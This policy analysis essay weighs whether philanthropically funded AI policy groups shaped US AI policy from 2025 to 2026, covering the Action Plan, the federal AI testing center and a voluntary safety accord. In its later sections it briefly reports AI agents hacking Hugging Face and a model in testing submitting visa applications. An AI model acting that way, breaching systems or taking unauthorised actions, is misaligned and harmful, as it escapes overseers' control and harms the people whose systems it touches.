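The administration's AI task force also seems to look elsewhere for advice. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, planned to start with the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries. Kupor also expected the group to stay in close touch with AI companies. He didn't mention think tanks, though this was one interview at the start of 120 days of work.

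Horizon has the most direct route into government because it pays people to work there. In 2023 its fellows included staff for Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Its programs helped more than 150 people move into technology policy in the three years to December 2025, according to Horizon's annual review, as quoted by Longterm Wiki. A 2026 call for applications, which Rutgers posted on a jobs site, still offers one or two years of funding, starting in 2027, for work in executive branch offices, Congress and think tanks.

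Horizon therefore outlasted the change of president and the conservative press's investigations. What happened to its placements in Republican offices is less clear. The figure of 150 combines offices of both parties with agencies and think tanks, and the call shows which jobs Horizon hopes to fill but not which offices have agreed to take a fellow.

Young's office is the most promising place to look for an effect. In February 2026, he joined another Republican and two Democrats in introducing a bill to write the federal AI safety institute into law, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. A version of the bill had cleared a Senate committee in 2024. Open Philanthropy funded the fellowship before the fellow joined Young's office, and the bill came later. But Young was already one of Chuck Schumer's main partners on AI legislation, which may be why his office wanted a fellow.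 There is no public report that the fellow worked on the bill, and Young would probably have supported something like it anyway.

### Did grantees shape the AI Action Plan?

ARI has the strongest claim to have influenced the AI Action Plan. In *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, published on ARI's site, MacKenzie writes that the plan includes "a number of proposals" ARI had shared with the administration. MacKenzie lists tighter export controls, biosecurity, synthetic media, help for workers, a federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and tests of models for national security risks.

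Open Philanthropy's 2024 grant to ARI came before the plan. But the evidence that ARI influenced the plan is ARI's own statement, which shows that the plan overlaps with its suggestions, not that it adopted them because of ARI. Other groups had made some of the same suggestions. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organization, also says it had developed and shared ideas on interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally. Both groups may have contributed, or officials may have already wanted this research.

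So many people sent recommendations that the Institute for Progress built a website to sort them. Its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) presents the tool as a way to speed up the manual reading of public comments. With so many submissions and roughly a hundred actions in the plan, many groups were bound to find their ideas in it. A match with an unusual proposal that only one group had made would be better evidence of influence. Export controls are a poor test because they already had support in both parties. The incident-response idea is a little more specific, but it still isn't obviously ARI's own.

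The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) makes a more modest claim. One of its writers linked the plan's measures for faster government use of AI to an earlier paper and a submission to the administration. Those measures include a "procurement toolbox" to help agencies buy AI systems. The writer had argued that powerful AI puts institutions at risk unless government adopts it as fast as the private sector does.

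This is a conservative group's idea about managing AI risk, and the Trump administration did something similar. FAI's two grants came first, but they were for AI safety policy, and it isn't clear that they paid for this paper. Even without FAI's advice, an administration that wanted to spread AI quickly would probably have made it easier for agencies to buy AI.

The Institute for Progress is harder to assess because its funder makes the largest claim on its behalf. When Coefficient Giving hired the institute's co-founder, Caleb Watney, it praised the institute's "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact", meaning results that would not have happened otherwise, but the announcement gives no examples. The institute's grants did come first, and its sorting tool may have saved officials time, but neither shows that one of its AI proposals changed the plan.

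Dean Ball, the plan's lead writer, took the risks seriously, which could have made him more willing to listen to grantees. But their influence is also harder to prove as a result, because he might have included the same measures without them. Early drafts, along with a record of which submissions prompted which changes, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

Adoption matters only if the government then acts. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* reports that most of the plan's 103 recommendations had seen progress after a year, but that delivery on infrastructure, energy, procurement and exports was incomplete. The plan's safety measures depended heavily on one small office in the Commerce Department.

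### The AI safety institute survived, but lost its independence

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brad Carson, ARI's president, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name", in a statement that MacKenzie published.

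For a while, funding across party lines seemed to keep influence in Washington. The Action Plan gave CAISI much of the work of evaluating models and monitoring new developments. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing that the center could "benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop. The Senate bill that Young sponsored followed a month later.

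The White House began to intervene in April, when it removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public reason for the departure.

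By November the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still no permanent head. Its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics feared the White House would alter or bury findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money.

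It needed the money. The Associated Press reports that its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's figure is $15 million, which includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund, and it says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply British spending of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

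The institute still exists and, according to Transformer's sources in mid-2026, was still testing models. Paul Christiano, a respected safety researcher who had led alignment work at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety. But the institute played only a small part in the administration's decision to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks had more influence.

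Grantees argued for the center. The Institute for Progress called it the government's main hub for tracking advanced AI and said $15 million was too little for its tasks. Both that institute and ARI had Open Philanthropy's support before the 2025 renaming. But OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the center more money, and Republican lawmakers had their own reasons to defend it. In a letter the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released in June, Ted Budd of North Carolina asked the White House to let the center publish where possible, arguing that its research made American AI developers more competitive. With support from industry, Kratsios and Republicans in Congress, the center would probably have survived without the grantees.

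A law would protect the center better, but the parties hindered each other on the legislation. In late June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to make the center permanent. The sponsors had hoped for closer to $100 million, but a procedural rule limited the bill to $20 million. Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the bill, told the committee it was "not possible right now" to know how much the center needed, according to Roll Call (2026).

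Obernolte's larger draft bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan would have gone further, but it also included preemption of state AI laws. Transformer reports that most Democrats found the preemption too broad, which left the draft almost no chance of passing in that Congress. Many of the funder's grantees also opposed preemption. Even with allies in both parties, their position on state laws made it harder to pass the most ambitious version of a federal institute they supported.

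### Who defeated the moratorium on state AI laws?

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. The House had already passed the moratorium, and its removal was less certain than the Senate's margin suggests.

Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, and because this was a budget bill, a simple majority would decide. With all 47 members of the Democratic caucus against the moratorium, four Republican votes would be enough to remove it, 51–49. With three, the vote would tie and the amendment would fail unless the vice president supported it. Four Republican senators had spoken out against the moratorium, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If nobody else switched, the amendment would need all four to avoid a tie.

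One of them, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, nearly switched sides when she and Ted Cruz of Texas agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. States that wanted certain federal broadband money would still have had to comply. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Democrats on an amendment to remove the whole provision. Once the provision was clearly going to lose, other Republicans had little reason to defend it, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

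Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, a conservative activist, did a lot to change Blackburn's mind. They spent the last day urging Bannon's audience to call senators and working against the moratorium in private. Republican staff and conservative technology lobbyists who were counting votes that night gave the two men all the credit for the reversal. The staff and lobbyists may have exaggerated, but the timing fits, because Blackburn backed out after a day of anger from the populist right.

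In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, Blackburn emphasized children, creators and the right of states to act until Congress does. The article also cites 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors who had objected. Other Republican opponents worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup (2025). These are long-standing conservative concerns and do not include catastrophic risk.

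Democrats also organized against the moratorium. Maria Cantwell of Washington held an online discussion with Blackburn and the attorneys general of both their states on 18 June, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. In the last days before the vote, Cantwell's office circulated letters of opposition from hundreds of organizations and officials.

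ARI helped organize the letter from 260 state lawmakers, 130 of them Republicans. The letter is public and came after ARI's 2024 grant, so it is the best evidence in the record that a grantee reached Republicans on an important question. A senator who worried about looking disloyal to Trump could point to Republican signers from their home state.

But the letter was one part of a broad campaign. Public Citizen's *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget* credits an "ideologically diverse coalition" that included 40 attorneys general, faith leaders and the 260 lawmakers. Without ARI, fewer Republicans might have signed the letter, but the governors, the attorneys general and Bannon would still have objected, so the moratorium would probably have failed anyway. The case for ARI's importance is that the vote was close before Blackburn's reversal, so a small push could have mattered.

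Bannon and Davis do not appear in Open Philanthropy's public AI policy grants. The funder's strategy assumed that people with credentials on the right could make a position acceptable to other conservatives, and in this case Bannon and Davis did so without its funding.

### From a voluntary accord to December deadlines

In 2026 the administration changed its approach to AI safety, though less steadily than its announcements suggest. In June, its plans to vet advanced models unsettled technology companies that had expected a hands-off government, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). But in mid-September Trump was still rejecting calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down. On 25 September, Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) described the administration and its allies as "lonely" in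 wanting faster development without ground rules from governments.

Four days later, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI) with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The one-page text, which Trump called "morally binding", cannot be enforced in court.

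The accord had no dates, but after a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

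This is progress for a funder that wants safeguards on the most advanced models, because an administration that had promised to remove barriers to AI was asking companies to hire auditors. But the idea was already circulating. Ball and Buchanan had called for mandatory audits in May, and the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published a draft bill in June with a section on audits by independent organizations. The draft would have required the largest developers to have a licensed auditor, although they could have ignored the auditor's recommendations. The accord lets companies choose their own auditors and drop the arrangement without breaking any law.

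Watney has said philanthropy's job is to make sure there are "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" when officials need them. The accord loosely fits that description, since the idea of audits was already available when a crisis came. But crediting a grantee would require evidence that it made the idea available or that officials adopted its version. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the signing without crediting any policy group.

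The clearest link to Coefficient Giving is through technical expertise. In July a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, as one of two main outside groups to analyze the breach. According to Smith, Coefficient Giving had helped Redwood get started and had given it $36 million in November 2025, before the breach. Alexander Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

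He has an obvious interest in thinking so, but he may well be right, because few other customers would have paid for years of such research. That doesn't show that Redwood brought about the accord, though. Even without Redwood, OpenAI would have needed to explain the breach, and the White House would have heard about it. Redwood's usefulness also didn't depend on which party trusted it.

### What else could explain the change?

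Security failures best explain the accord. Basu presents it as Washington's response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far, and the companies' promises closely fit that account. Their controls are supposed to stop models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That describes what happened to Hugging Face much better than it describes the older worry that AI might help someone build a biological weapon.

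The pattern continued in October, when an Anthropic model in testing submitted visa applications, prompting the task force's first action, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). But incidents can't explain everything. The June plans to vet models came before the July breach, so concern about new models' capabilities was already having some effect. The White House also resisted for more than two months after the breach, so other pressures probably influenced when it acted.

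Populist conservatives were one of those pressures. The administration's vetting plans followed within weeks of the May 2026 letter in which Bannon and other Trump loyalists asked for government approval of powerful models. The letter came from Humans First, whose only known link to Open Philanthropy was distant. The accord also gave the populists much less than they had asked for, since the companies, not the government, will decide whether a model is ready.

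Voters were anxious too, and the accord came five weeks before the midterm elections. Kupor told Curi that officials had to show they took people's "anxieties and the concerns seriously". In November, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to an NBC exit poll that Gage cites. Voters also sided against the industry on 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers. Those results can't have caused the September accord, but politicians could have anticipated them. Many voters were probably worried about electricity bills and land rather than rogue models. Trump did little to satisfy those voters at the signing, where he backed a rapid expansion of data centers despite local objections, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

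Concern about child safety explains a lot about the moratorium but very little about the accord. Blackburn had worked on children's online safety for years, and a ban on state laws directly threatened that work. The September and December promises are about controlling models and auditing companies. A campaign led by parents would more likely have produced age limits or rules for chatbots.

Anthropic's lobbying is the hardest explanation to judge. The company wanted more oversight and had money and access, but for much of 2026 it was the administration's main target in AI. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the libertarian R Street Institute, described a "vibe shift" in which the priority had become "taking down Anthropic", in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). Dario Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Sacks treated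 it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. If Anthropic's lobbying had been decisive, the accord would probably have been stronger. The company may have had more influence through its models' capabilities, since officials had to respond to Mythos whether or not they liked Anthropic.

Officials inside the administration also disagreed about oversight. Bessent and Wiles had been encouraging some, including voluntary government reviews of new models, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worried that it would slow development and reduce competition. There is no public evidence that a grantee persuaded either Bessent or Wiles. Without any of the funder's US policy grants, incidents and public anxiety would have strengthened their position, and a voluntary accord in the fall of 2026 still seems more likely than not.

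### What the grantees lost

Losses of influence are easier to document than gains. Trump revoked the Biden executive order that RAND had helped shape, and the licensing that several grantees wanted has not become law. The government's safety testers can no longer publish their results, so outsiders can't check how well the new audits are working.

Some senior officials, including Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were also openly hostile, and groups such as the Bull Moose Project treated the grantees as partisan. A group with that reputation can lose meetings without anyone recording it, so the public evidence probably understates the damage.

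Not all Republicans shared this hostility. ARI got Republicans to sign its letter in the same year that Sacks attacked the movement. Young, Budd, Blackburn and Obernolte all supported the federal testing center in some form while the White House was weakening it. The grantees' bipartisan approach seems to have worked better with legislators, who have their own voters and can defy a president of their party, than with officials the president can fire.

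More conservative grantees might have helped with some of these problems. A trusted group on the right could have defended the testing center on national security grounds before the White House silenced it, and Budd's letter suggests that at least some Republicans would have listened. Such a group seems less likely to have saved Burns's job. The administration objected to Burns's past at Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's ties to that company would have made any grantee an awkward advocate.
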